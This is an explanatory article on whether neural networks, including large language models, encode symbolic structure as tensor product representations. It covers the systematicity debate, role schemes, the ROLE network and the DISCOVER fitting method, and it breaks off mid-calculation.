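# Recovering symbolic structure from distributed representations in neural networks

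## How a vector can hold an arrangement of symbols

A neural network converts its input, such as a sentence, a sum or a piece of computer code, into a list of numbers called a vector. It then passes that vector through many stages of arithmetic to produce an output. The vector at any one point in this computation is called a representation, a hidden state or an encoding.

Logicians, linguists and programmers describe their subjects with symbols, which are discrete units with definite places in a larger structure. A linguist, for example, draws a sentence as a tree with words at the ends of its branches. Neural networks compute with vectors and contain nothing that looks like a tree, yet they now lead in language, mathematics and coding, which researchers had long treated as symbolic. One possible explanation is that the vectors contain symbolic structure in a form that people can't see by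 reading the numbers.

Testing that idea requires an exact proposal for how a vector could hold such structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one in 1990, called the tensor product representation. Two preprints from August 2026 treat it as a hypothesis about modern networks: *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues) and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy). Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

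### What a plain sum leaves out

Much work in that field assumes, openly or not, the linear representation hypothesis. This is the view that a representation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the concepts are $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and $e(c)$ is the vector for concept $c$, the representation is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e(c_i).$$

McCoy and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with the sentence *dogs jump*. If the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), the vector for the sentence is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). The hypothesis has proved useful. For example, researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a language model, and when they amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

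Addition ignores order, however. If *cats* is (2, 1) and *dogs* is (0, 3), the two nouns add up to (2, 4) in both *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*, and a vector for *chase* shifts both totals by the same amount. The two sentences therefore have the same encoding, although they differ in meaning. The same thing happens with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call the question of how a network, usually the brain, can tie a piece of content to its position the binding problem.

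One fix is to keep the sum but use finer concepts, replacing the vector for *cats* with one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. This distinguishes the two sentences, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 positions would need a million vectors, whereas representing words and positions separately would need only 50,020. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models have learned so many concepts. The number alone may not rule this out, since large networks have a lot of capacity. Zhang and McCoy also object that atomic pairs fail to capture how the concepts are related, which is harder to solve by making the network larger. If cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are two arbitrary vectors, nothing in the encoding shows that they involve the same animal.

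### The challenge of 1988

The philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn made this complaint in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) about connectionism, a research programme that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. They compared two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". One is a network with a node labelled "A&B", a node labelled "A", and a connection that carries activity from the first to the second. The other has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains A as a part, and the rule applies however long P and Q are. In the network, the node labelled "A&B" has no parts. Only its label does, and changing every label would not affect how the network runs.

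The tape machine has constituent structure, which means that its meaningful expressions have parts that are themselves meaningful. The network lacks this structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must have it, because thought is systematic: the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of the debate, gives the stock example that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". Constituent structure explains this easily, since both sentences use the same parts and the same way of combining them. In a network without constituents, understanding each sentence is a separate ability, and training might produce one without the other.

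Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered whether finer concepts could fix the problem. If the belief that John loves Mary is the set of features John-subject, loves and Mary-object, then adding the belief that Bill hates Sally produces the same combined set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-object doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. A still finer feature, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, could distinguish the two cases, but the number of primitive features would then approach the number of sentences in the language, when we would hope for something closer to the number of words.

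They accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the abstract model of a general computer, and therefore any symbol system. But they argued that in that case the network is only the hardware and the psychology is still symbolic. Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma for connectionists: either networks fail to reproduce systematic thought, or they reproduce it by implementing a classical symbol system and so add nothing new to the explanation of the mind.

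Russin and colleagues recount two good replies to the first half of the dilemma. In 1993, David Chalmers observed that the argument rests on features that every network has, so it would also rule out systematicity in a network that implements a classical machine, which everyone agrees would be systematic. In 1997, Robert Hadley added that a programmer can make a classical machine unsystematic, so a symbolic architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. These replies undercut the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but they do not explain how a network could be systematic without simply being a symbol machine.

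### Fillers, roles and the tensor product

Smolensky (1990) asked that constructive question in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, and reports that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted to give networks the source of the symbols' power while keeping the ordinary style of network computation. He did not want them merely to implement symbolic systems, because he expected such networks to be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults than those systems but just as brittle.

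He starts by describing a structure as a set of pairs, each made up of a filler and a role. A filler is a content element, such as a word, digit or letter. A role is the position that the filler occupies, such as subject or third from the left. The string *aba* consists of *a* in the first position, *b* in the second and *a* in the third. The set needs no order because the roles record the arrangement. Adding vectors for the pairs therefore doesn't lose the arrangement, unlike adding vectors for the symbols alone.

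Next, every filler gets a vector $f$ and every role gets a vector $r$. Binding means combining a filler with its role so that the pairing can be recovered, and Smolensky binds with the tensor product. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ contains every product of one entry of $f$ with one entry of $r$. For two ordinary vectors this is a matrix, with the entries of $f$ running down the rows and those of $r$ across the columns, which linear algebra writes as $f r^\top$. The tensor product representation (TPR) of the whole structure is the sum over all its role-filler pairs:

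$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i r_i^\top .$$

Unbinding is the linear operation that recovers the filler of a given role. For role $j$ it needs a vector $u_j$ whose dot product with $r_j$ is 1 and whose dot product with every other role vector is 0. Multiplying the matrix by this vector removes every pair except the wanted one:

$$T u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j .$$

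A TPR is a sum of vectors, with one term for each pair, so it is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. It adds the constraint that the vector for cats-as-subject must be the product of a *cats* vector, used whenever cats appear, and a subject vector, used for every subject.

Smolensky pointed out that nearly all earlier networks for structured data had used special cases of TPRs. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a window of seven letters, with a separate pool of units for each position and one unit in each pool for each possible letter. This is a TPR in which each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the positions in separate pools. Smolensky compared these pools to the registers of a conventional computer and considered them unnatural in a network. If the role vectors have many non-zero entries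 instead, every unit can help encode every constituent.

### A worked example

Take *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (0, 3) as before, and let the roles be subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The verb can wait, since it is the same in both sentences. For *cats chase dogs* the two bindings and their sum are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

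For *dogs chase cats* the nouns change places:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices differ, so the encoding now distinguishes the sentences. To read the fillers back, one needs the unbinding vectors. Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, give a recipe that serves here: write the vectors as the columns of a matrix, invert the matrix, and take the rows of the inverse. For these two roles the recipe gives (1, −1) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The first has dot product 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1), as it should, and the second has 0 and 1. Applied to the first sentence, they return

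$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix},$$

which are *cats* and *dogs*. The same two vectors, applied to the second matrix, return *dogs* as subject and *cats* as object. Nobody needs to know in advance which words the sentence contains, because one unbinding vector for each role works for every filler.

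### When unbinding is exact, and what it costs

The example works because its two role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. In general, unbinding is exact when no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. It is easy to see what goes wrong otherwise. Bring back the verb, with *chase* = (1, 1), and give the verb role the vector (0, 1). The matrix for *cats chase dogs* becomes

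$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and the subject's unbinding vector now returns (1, 0). That is neither noun. It is *cats* minus *chase*, because the verb role happens to equal the object role minus the subject role. No better unbinding vector exists. Any vector that gives 1 for the subject and 0 for the object must give −1 for the verb. Three independent roles need at least three dimensions.

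The number of entries in a TPR is the filler dimension multiplied by the role dimension. Exact unbinding requires at least as many role dimensions as the string has letters, so the matrix grows with the length of the string. With 50 numbers for each filler, a string of six letters needs a matrix of at least 300 entries, and a string of 100 letters needs at least 5,000. The number of different fillers matters less, because unbinding returns the right vector whether or not the filler vectors are independent. A large vocabulary can therefore share a small filler space as long as the network can still tell the vectors apart.

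A network may not need to recover fillers exactly. If the role vectors are nearly perpendicular, unbinding returns the correct filler plus small amounts of the others, and the nearest vector in the vocabulary will usually be the right one. McCoy and colleagues cite 2020 work by Haley and Smolensky in which unbinding stayed highly accurate even though the roles were not independent. In 1990, Smolensky called this property graceful saturation, meaning that a network of fixed size can take in structures of any length, with accuracy declining gradually as they grow.

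### Structures inside structures

Flat roles such as subject and object are not enough to represent Fodor and Pylyshyn's harder example, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which has two subjects and two objects. Unbinding the subject would return the sum of *John* and *Bill*, and swapping Mary with Sally would leave the matrix unchanged. The binding problem therefore recurs at the level of clauses, because the matrix does not record which subject goes with which object.

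The remedy is to let a role be a structure too. Mary's role is then "object of the first clause", and its vector is the tensor product of a vector for object and a vector for first clause. Each term in the sum now has three factors:

$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{object} \otimes \text{first} .$$

The result is an array with three indices instead of two. To find the object of the first clause, one first unbinds the clause, which is itself an ordinary TPR, and then unbinds the object from it. This requires only a handful of new role vectors, which combine with all the old ones, so the number of primitive features does not explode. If the clause roles are "cause" and "effect", the same method distinguishes "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from its reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought feature sets could not do this without still more special-purpose primitives.

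Trees follow the same pattern. In a binary tree every branching point has a left and a right part, and each part may be a tree in its own right. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the vectors for left and right, the encoding of a tree is

$$T(\text{tree}) = T(\text{left part}) \otimes r_0 + T(\text{right part}) \otimes r_1 .$$

A word three levels down is therefore bound to three role vectors, which together give the path to it from the top. Words at different depths produce arrays of different shapes, so the full encoding keeps a separate block for each depth. These blocks grow quickly with depth. With 100 numbers per filler vector and two per role vector, the block for depth five has 3,200 entries and the block for depth ten has 102,400. Encodings of logical statements also become large. Smolensky and colleagues encode a proposition with three arguments as the tensor product of four symbol vectors,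 and use these encodings to answer questions such as where an apple was before it was in the kitchen. The inference is exact, but symbol vectors of only 100 entries would give an array with 100 million.

A vector can therefore have constituents, in the sense of parts that can be recovered from it. Researchers still disagreed after 1990 about whether those parts have causal powers of their own, as the symbols on a classical machine's tape do.

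### Why the numbers look meaningless

A trained network's representation is a single vector whose length was settled by its designers, and there is no reason for that length to equal a filler dimension times a role dimension. Nor is there a reason for the network's own coordinates to line up with the entries of a tidy matrix. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a looser form, the linearly transformed TPR. It is a TPR flattened into one long vector, multiplied by a matrix $W$ and shifted by a vector $b$:

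$$E = W\,\mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b .$$

Here vec means flattening, and the matrix $W$ can stretch, rotate and resize the flattened vector. The target vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 entries in the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues examined.

A small case, adapted from theirs, shows what the transformation does to the numbers. Encode the letters A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, and a pair of letters as the two numbers in order, so that CA is (3, 1). Anyone can read that code. Now apply

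$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}-7\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

CA becomes (−2, 4.5), BA becomes (−4, 3.5) and AA becomes (−6, 2.5). Each coordinate now depends on both letters, and a reader who saw only one of these vectors could not guess the pair. Yet moving the first letter one step along the alphabet always adds (2, 1), whatever the second letter is, and moving the second letter one step always adds (−1, 1). The nine possible pairs therefore still form a grid, though it is slanted and shifted. As long as $W$ has not collapsed any direction that matters, a later stage of the network can undo the change with more linear arithmetic.

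This is why inspecting individual entries, or individual artificial neurons, can reveal nothing even when the structure is perfectly regular. The regularity lies in how vectors for related inputs differ from each other. It also places a strong demand on any network that is supposed to have it. With roles counted from the left, every linearly transformed TPR must satisfy

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - E(\text{Q S}) + E(\text{V S}) = E(\text{V M Z}),$$

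because the unwanted Q and S cancel and exactly one copy of $b$ remains. An arbitrary assignment of vectors to strings would almost never obey such equations. The hypothesis is thus one that a real network could fail.

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) is any scheme, such as a TPR, that encodes symbol structures in vectors by binding and adding. Holographic reduced representations, another VSA, bind two vectors by summing the entries of their tensor product along diagonals, which gives a vector no longer than the originals. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major VSAs are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR, so a good fit with this form would not reveal which VSA a network uses.

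Smolensky designed TPRs for modellers to build into networks. Some colleagues thought this unnecessary because a network with the right learning rule would find suitable representations by itself. Smolensky replied in 1990 that the learning methods of the day were too weak for that, and that even if they improved, someone would still have to explain how the resulting representations worked. Learning methods have since improved enormously, and standard language models have no tensor products of fillers and roles built into them. McCoy and colleagues hypothesize that such networks learn TPR structure anyway. They make this claim only about the form of the finished vectors and leave open how a network would compute them.

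## Choosing which vectors to analyse and which roles to look for

An analyst can test whether a network's representations have TPR structure by fitting a linearly transformed TPR to them and measuring how closely it matches. McCoy and colleagues call this method DISCOVER, and the network under study is the target model. The analyst must first choose which of the network's vectors to approximate and which roles to assign to the elements of the input. A poor choice of either can make a structured network look unstructured.

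### Where the structure might be

The choice of vector is easiest in a network with an encoder, which turns the input into a single vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector alone. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) started with networks of this kind and trained them to copy strings of up to six digits. In the simplest version, the encoder reads one digit at a time, updates its vector after each, and passes the final vector to the decoder. If the decoder copies the string correctly from this vector, the vector must contain both the digits and their order.

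Transformers, the design behind most language models, produce one vector for each element of the input rather than a single vector for the whole input, and the decoder of a standard transformer can use all of them. On a short string of letters, each vector may need to contain only its own letter, so a good fit would reveal little about how the network combines several letters in one vector. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a bottleneck transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position. Every position in the encoder can draw on the whole string, so training can get the network to encode all of it in that first vector.

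Another candidate is the sentence embedding, a single vector that summarises a sentence for a later task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. This vector may not encode the order of the words. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues analysed four systems that produce sentence embeddings and found that a model that ignores word order approximated the embeddings nearly as well as models with structured roles. They suggested that the embeddings encode the words plus some incomplete structural information, but they could not rule out a structure they had not tested.

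The choice is harder still in a large language model, which splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and produces one vector per token at each of its many layers. The sentence *Dogs jump.* typically gives three vectors at every layer. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop. In the models they studied, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence.

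### The full stop as a summary of its sentence

Some earlier evidence supports this choice. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) took the vectors of a single token, pooled them across layers, and trained a copy of the language model to rebuild the text before that token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the copy rebuilt the text best from punctuation and determiners such as *the*, and worst from nouns. This supports choosing a full stop over a noun, but not over a determiner. The same team also found that deleting punctuation from test questions lowered accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on a multiple-choice exam benchmark and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that hides facts in long passages. These drops are weak evidence about where the model stores information, because deleting punctuation also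 makes a text harder to follow.

McCoy and colleagues ran a more direct check before fitting any TPR. They took the full stop's vector from one layer of a language model and trained a separate decoder, a six-layer transformer, to write out the preceding words from that vector alone. They first rescaled the entries of the vectors to have the same average and spread, because a few very large entries can otherwise swamp the rest. They repeated this for five layers in each of seven language models, with three kinds of text:

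- **Simple sentences** of the form *The spy helped the poet*, built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs. There are 102,400 such sentences, and the decoders trained on 80% of them.
- **Lists** of three to five different nouns, from a vocabulary of 300.
- **Complex sentences**, which could be passive or contain a second clause, such as *The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer*.

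The decoders rebuilt the simple sentences perfectly at every layer. They typically got more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the complex sentences right. A reconstruction counted only if every word was correct and in its place, so a decoder that recovered the five nouns of a list but ordered them at random would succeed once in 120 attempts. In the simple sentences, a decoder that chose the subject noun at random would be wrong about half the time. The full stop's vector therefore contains a good deal of information about word order as well as content.

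However, the sentences came from small artificial grammars that the decoders could learn during training, so high scores do not show that the vector for a full stop can store an arbitrary sentence. More importantly, the decoder is an extra network. Its success shows that the vector contains the information, but the language model itself might never use it.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as *Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?* One layer at a time, they set the vectors of all full stops and question marks to zero to test whether those vectors were necessary, then kept only those vectors to test whether they were sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient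 in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, much of the effect in later layers came from the question mark at the end of the prompt.

They also replaced the vector of the first full stop with one from a different prompt and asked a question about that prompt's sentence. If the full stop's vector passes information about its sentence to later tokens, the model should answer according to the other prompt's sentence. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell, while in Gemma the replacement had a negligible effect.

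These results are compatible with the decoding check, because a sentence can be recoverable from its full stop's vector even if the model gets the same information from the words themselves. The two studies also used different models, and zeroing a vector is a drastic change that may disrupt a network for other reasons. Given these results, though, a successful decomposition of the full stop's vector describes how the model stores a sentence there but doesn't show how much the model depends on that copy.

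McCoy and colleagues addressed this problem by analysing every token at every layer of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They fitted a separate TPR model at each layer, replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the varying part of the prompt, and let GPT-OSS write the answer. This needs no extra decoder, because GPT-OSS's own accuracy on the task shows whether it has the relevant information. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the exercises in turning active sentences into passive ones, and more than 96% of the problems in the other four tasks. The drawback is that analysing this single model took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

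### What a role scheme predicts

A role scheme is a hypothesis about which role each element of an input receives. For a string of letters, the fillers are simply the letters, but there are several reasonable ways to describe their positions. These are the five that McCoy and colleagues tried, applied to the string Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1 from left | 2 from left | 3 from left | 4 from left |
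| Right-to-left | 4 from right | 3 from right | 2 from right | 1 from right |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Wickelroles | # and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and # |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

The bidirectional role gives the number of letters before and after the filler. A Wickelrole gives the letters on either side of the filler, with # for the edge of the string. It is named after Wickelgren, who proposed this kind of coding in 1969.

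Each scheme implies a different relationship between the vectors for different strings. With left-to-right roles, adding C to the end of any three-letter string changes the vector by the same amount, because the first three letters keep their roles. With right-to-left roles, adding C to the end gives the original three letters new roles, and it is adding C to the front that changes the vector by the same amount for every string.

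Bidirectional roles predict neither regularity. A letter's positions from the left and right ends together fix the length of the string, so Q M Z and Q M Z C have no role-filler pairs in common. The scheme predicts only that replacing one letter with another at a given position has the same effect in all strings of the same length. Because it is less restrictive, it can also fit encodings that use either one-directional scheme, so a good bidirectional fit does not prove that the network encodes position from both ends.

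With Wickelroles, replacing M with V in Q M Z C changes three pairs, because Q and Z each get a new neighbour. The scheme also needs 27 × 27 = 729 roles for 26 letters and the edge marker, compared with 21 bidirectional roles for strings of up to six letters. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would need about 2.5 billion, so the 2018 study left Wickelroles out of its analysis of sentences.

Bag-of-words gives every filler the same role vector $r$. The role then factors out of the sum:

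$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \otimes r = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right) \otimes r .$$

The remaining scheme, bag-of-words, sums the concept vectors and ignores their order. It predicts the same vector for every rearrangement of the same letters, so it serves as the null hypothesis that the network encodes which elements are present but not how they are arranged. If a structured scheme fits no better than bag-of-words, its fit is not evidence of structure.

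Bag-of-words roles are a useful null hypothesis only if they can approximate some networks well, and McCoy and colleagues checked that they can. These roles gave poor approximations of networks that had learned to copy or reverse a string, for which order matters. They worked reasonably well for networks trained to put letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. Bidirectional roles still did better for most of the network designs, so some information about the original order seems to survive even when the task doesn't require it.

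### Roles for lists, sentences and code

Other inputs allow other roles. For lists of nouns, McCoy and colleagues tried predecessor roles, in which each word's role is the word before it. In *lion, trouble, kindness*, the role of *trouble* is "after *lion*". One can rebuild a list by finding which word follows each one, provided no word occurs twice. The scheme needs 301 roles for a vocabulary of 300 nouns, while bidirectional roles need only 12 for lists of three to five words.

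Roles can also be based on a word's grammatical position in the sentence. Subject, verb and object are enough for the simple sentences, but those sentences cannot show whether the network uses grammar, because the subject is always the second word and the object always the fifth. In the complex sentences, a word's grammatical role does not determine its linear position. For these, McCoy and colleagues defined a syntactic role as the path from a word to the root of the sentence's dependency parse, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In one of their examples, *painter* is the subject of the main verb, and its role consists of those two labels. An adjective in a subordinate clause has a longer path, through its noun and the verb of its clause. Under this scheme, the subject of a sentence should contribute the same vector whether it is the second word or the third, whereas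 under bidirectional roles the vectors should differ. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues used a simpler version for strings of digits, with paths such as "left child of the right child of the root".

When McCoy and colleagues analysed every token in GPT-OSS, they also had to decide how many role-filler pairs each vector might contain. In *The spy helped the poet*, the vector for *helped* might encode only *helped*, or also *The* and *spy*. They tested both options with bidirectional roles and with task-specific roles. In the code task, for example, one role is "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x".

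The task-specific version with several pairs per vector uses pair roles. Each role combines the position of the word being encoded with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. When *spy* is the subject of *helped* and *poet* is the object, *spy* has the role "subject noun, as encoded at the verb" inside the vector for *helped* and "subject noun, as encoded at the object noun" inside the vector for *poet*. Pair roles allow for the possibility that a word affects different parts of a sentence differently. In *The tall poet helped the spy*, *tall* describes the poet, so it probably affects the vector for *poet* differently from the vector for *spy*.

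If a token's vector encodes only that token, the schemes with one pair per vector should do as well as those with several. If the model represents all inputs in the same general way, bidirectional roles should do as well as task-specific ones. But the researchers had to write a parsing procedure for each task to define the task-specific roles, so they needed to know a great deal about the structure before looking for it.

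### Learning the roles from the vectors

An analyst who doesn't know which roles to look for can use a second network to find them. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a network, called ROLE. It needs only a set of inputs and the target model's vector for each.

1. ROLE starts with a set of vectors for the fillers and 50 vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{50}$ for roles that have no meaning yet.
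2. A recurrent network goes through the input and gives each word $t$ a set of weights $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,50}$, which are positive and sum to 1.
3. The word's role vector is the weighted average of the 50 role vectors, $r_t = \sum_k a_{t,k} v_k$.
4. ROLE binds each filler to its role vector, adds up the results and applies a linear transformation, as in any linearly transformed TPR.
5. Training adjusts all these parts together to reduce the squared difference between the result and the target model's vector.

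On its own, this procedure could give every word an arbitrary blend of roles. Soulos and colleagues therefore added a penalty made up of three terms:

$$R_1=\sum_{t,k} a_{t,k}(1-a_{t,k}), \qquad R_2=-\sum_{t,k} a_{t,k}^2, \qquad R_3=\sum_k \bigl(s_k(1-s_k)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first two terms are smallest when each word puts all its weight on one role. A word split evenly between two roles adds 0.5 to $R_1$, while a word with a single role adds nothing. Since each word's weights sum to 1, $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ only by the number of words, so using both has the same effect as doubling one. In the third term, $s_k$ is the total weight that the input's words place on role $k$. This term is smallest when every total is 0 or 1, which discourages two words from sharing a role. The penalty cannot create structure in the target model's vectors, because it applies only to ROLE and the target model has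 already finished training.

Soulos and colleagues tested ROLE on SCAN, an artificial task of translating commands into sequences of actions. For example, *jump opposite left* becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". Their target model was a recurrent network that compressed each command into 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly. They measured success by substitution accuracy, which is how often the target model's decoder gives the right output when it receives the fitted TPR in place of the real vector.

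None of the hand-designed role schemes worked well. Wickelroles reached 44.00% and bidirectional roles 10.72%, while left-to-right, right-to-left, tree and bag-of-words roles all stayed below 7%. The learned roles reached 94.83%.

That comparison favours ROLE somewhat, because the weights in its blended roles could carry extra information about the rest of the command, which discrete roles could not. When Soulos and colleagues forced each word to take its highest-weighted role after training, accuracy fell to 81.71% on average and varied widely between runs. When they instead trained an ordinary TPR model from the start with those single roles as labels, accuracy recovered to 92.44%, so most of the success does not depend on blending.

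### Reading rules off the learned roles

The learned roles are only numbers, so someone has to work out what they mean. Soulos and colleagues examined the role assignments in the training commands and wrote 47 rules that predict them. The rules matched ROLE's choices exactly for 98.7% of these commands and worked equally well on commands from the test set. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles.

Some of the rules make sense for the task. Role 30 belongs only to the word *and*, and role 17 occurs only in commands that contain *after*. These two roles show whether a command has two parts and whether the actions must come out in reverse order. In a command with *after*, the last word of the first part has role 8 and the last word of the second part has role 46. Marking the last word is useful because *twice* or *thrice*, if present, always comes at the end of a part. In *jump around left after walk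 thrice*, *left* has role 8 and *thrice* has role 46.

Other rules are much less tidy. In a command with *and*, role 46 can mark a first word instead of a last one, and in a single command it can mark the action word. Some assignments depend on whether *thrice* occurs elsewhere in the command. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is clear rule by rule but not as a whole, and suggest that its complexity might help to explain why such networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of SCAN command. They also compare the 47 rules with the 151,688 needed to treat every word in every command separately. This comparison is generous because a memorised list of every case is the worst possible explanation. The rules' success on test commands is better evidence that they capture a real pattern. However, that pattern is in ROLE's output, and it describes the target model only as well as ROLE approximates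 it. Editing the target model's vectors based on these roles changed its output as expected, which supports the link between the two.

Learning the roles does not always reveal structure. Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to the four sentence-embedding systems from the 2018 study. Compared with bag-of-words, its error was about 40% lower for one system, 21% lower for another and 7% lower for a third, but 5% higher for the fourth. They concluded that the results gave no evidence of compositional structure in these embeddings. They added that models that ignore word order can do very well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, so training on such tasks may not require an encoder to store structure.

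### Supplying roles or learning them

Soulos is also an author of the 2026 preprint, but McCoy and colleagues chose to supply the roles by hand. They distinguish between finding out what information a representation contains and finding out how it is encoded, and they wanted to answer only the second question. For a list of letters or a Python function, people already know the relevant structure. If a TPR with roles based on that structure fits well, the result is directly about how the structure is encoded, and nobody has to interpret a set of numbered roles afterwards.

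With this approach, a poor fit is hard to interpret. The 2018 study included a recurrent network that read digits from both directions, and none of the six role schemes approximated it well. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether the network used roles they had not considered, encoded order in some way other than a TPR, or had no reliable encoding at all, since it copied only 83% of the strings correctly. On SCAN, an analyst who had tried only the hand-made schemes would have stopped at 44% and might have wrongly concluded that the network had no TPR structure.

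It therefore makes sense to specify roles by hand when the structure of the task is known, and to learn them when it isn't or when the obvious schemes fail on a network that performs well. McCoy and colleagues expect that extending DISCOVER to the full range of text that language models handle will probably require learned roles, because nobody can write a parsing procedure for every kind of input. Soulos and colleagues didn't study transformers because ROLE needs a single vector for each input. The vector at the full stop could serve this purpose, but McCoy and colleagues used only hand-made roles there, so we don't yet know what roles a network like ROLE would learn from a large language model.

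## Fitting a tensor product model and testing it by substitution

Once an analyst has chosen the vectors and a role scheme, DISCOVER fits a linearly transformed TPR to the vectors, then tests whether the rest of the network can use the fitted vectors in place of the originals. McCoy and colleagues introduce the method with a small network that reverses lists of one to six capital letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder and decoder are gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each update. The encoder turns the whole list into one vector of 64 numbers, and the decoder produces the reversed list from that vector.

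### The procedure

For this network, the method has six steps:

1. Train the target model and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run a set of lists through the encoder and record the vector $E(S)$ for each list $S$.
3. Divide each list into fillers and roles. With bidirectional roles, Q M Z consists of Q in role (0, 2), M in role (1, 1) and Z in role (2, 0).
4. Set up a vector for every filler and every role, together with the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, all with arbitrary starting values.
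5. Adjust all these numbers together to make the mean squared error between the fitted vectors and the real ones as small as possible.
6. Take lists that played no part in the fitting, compute their fitted vectors, and feed these to the target model's own decoder. Substitution accuracy is the share of these lists for which the output is entirely correct.

The fitted vector and the error in step 5 are

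$$\hat{E}(S) = W\,\mathrm{vec}\!\left(\sum_{i} f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{S}\bigl\lVert E(S)-\hat{E}(S)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of lists and $d$ is the length of the target vector, here 64.

This error compares only vectors, so the fit is not trained to make the decoder produce the right letters. In step 6, the decoder keeps the weights it learned with the real encoder. If it still reverses the lists, a formula that adds one term per letter has replaced everything the recurrent encoder did. An output counts as wrong if it has even one wrong letter or ends too early or too late.

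### Counting the parameters

McCoy and colleagues gave each filler and each role a vector of 20 numbers. The flattened TPR therefore has 400 entries, and $W$ has to turn 400 numbers into 64. With 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles, the number of adjustable values is

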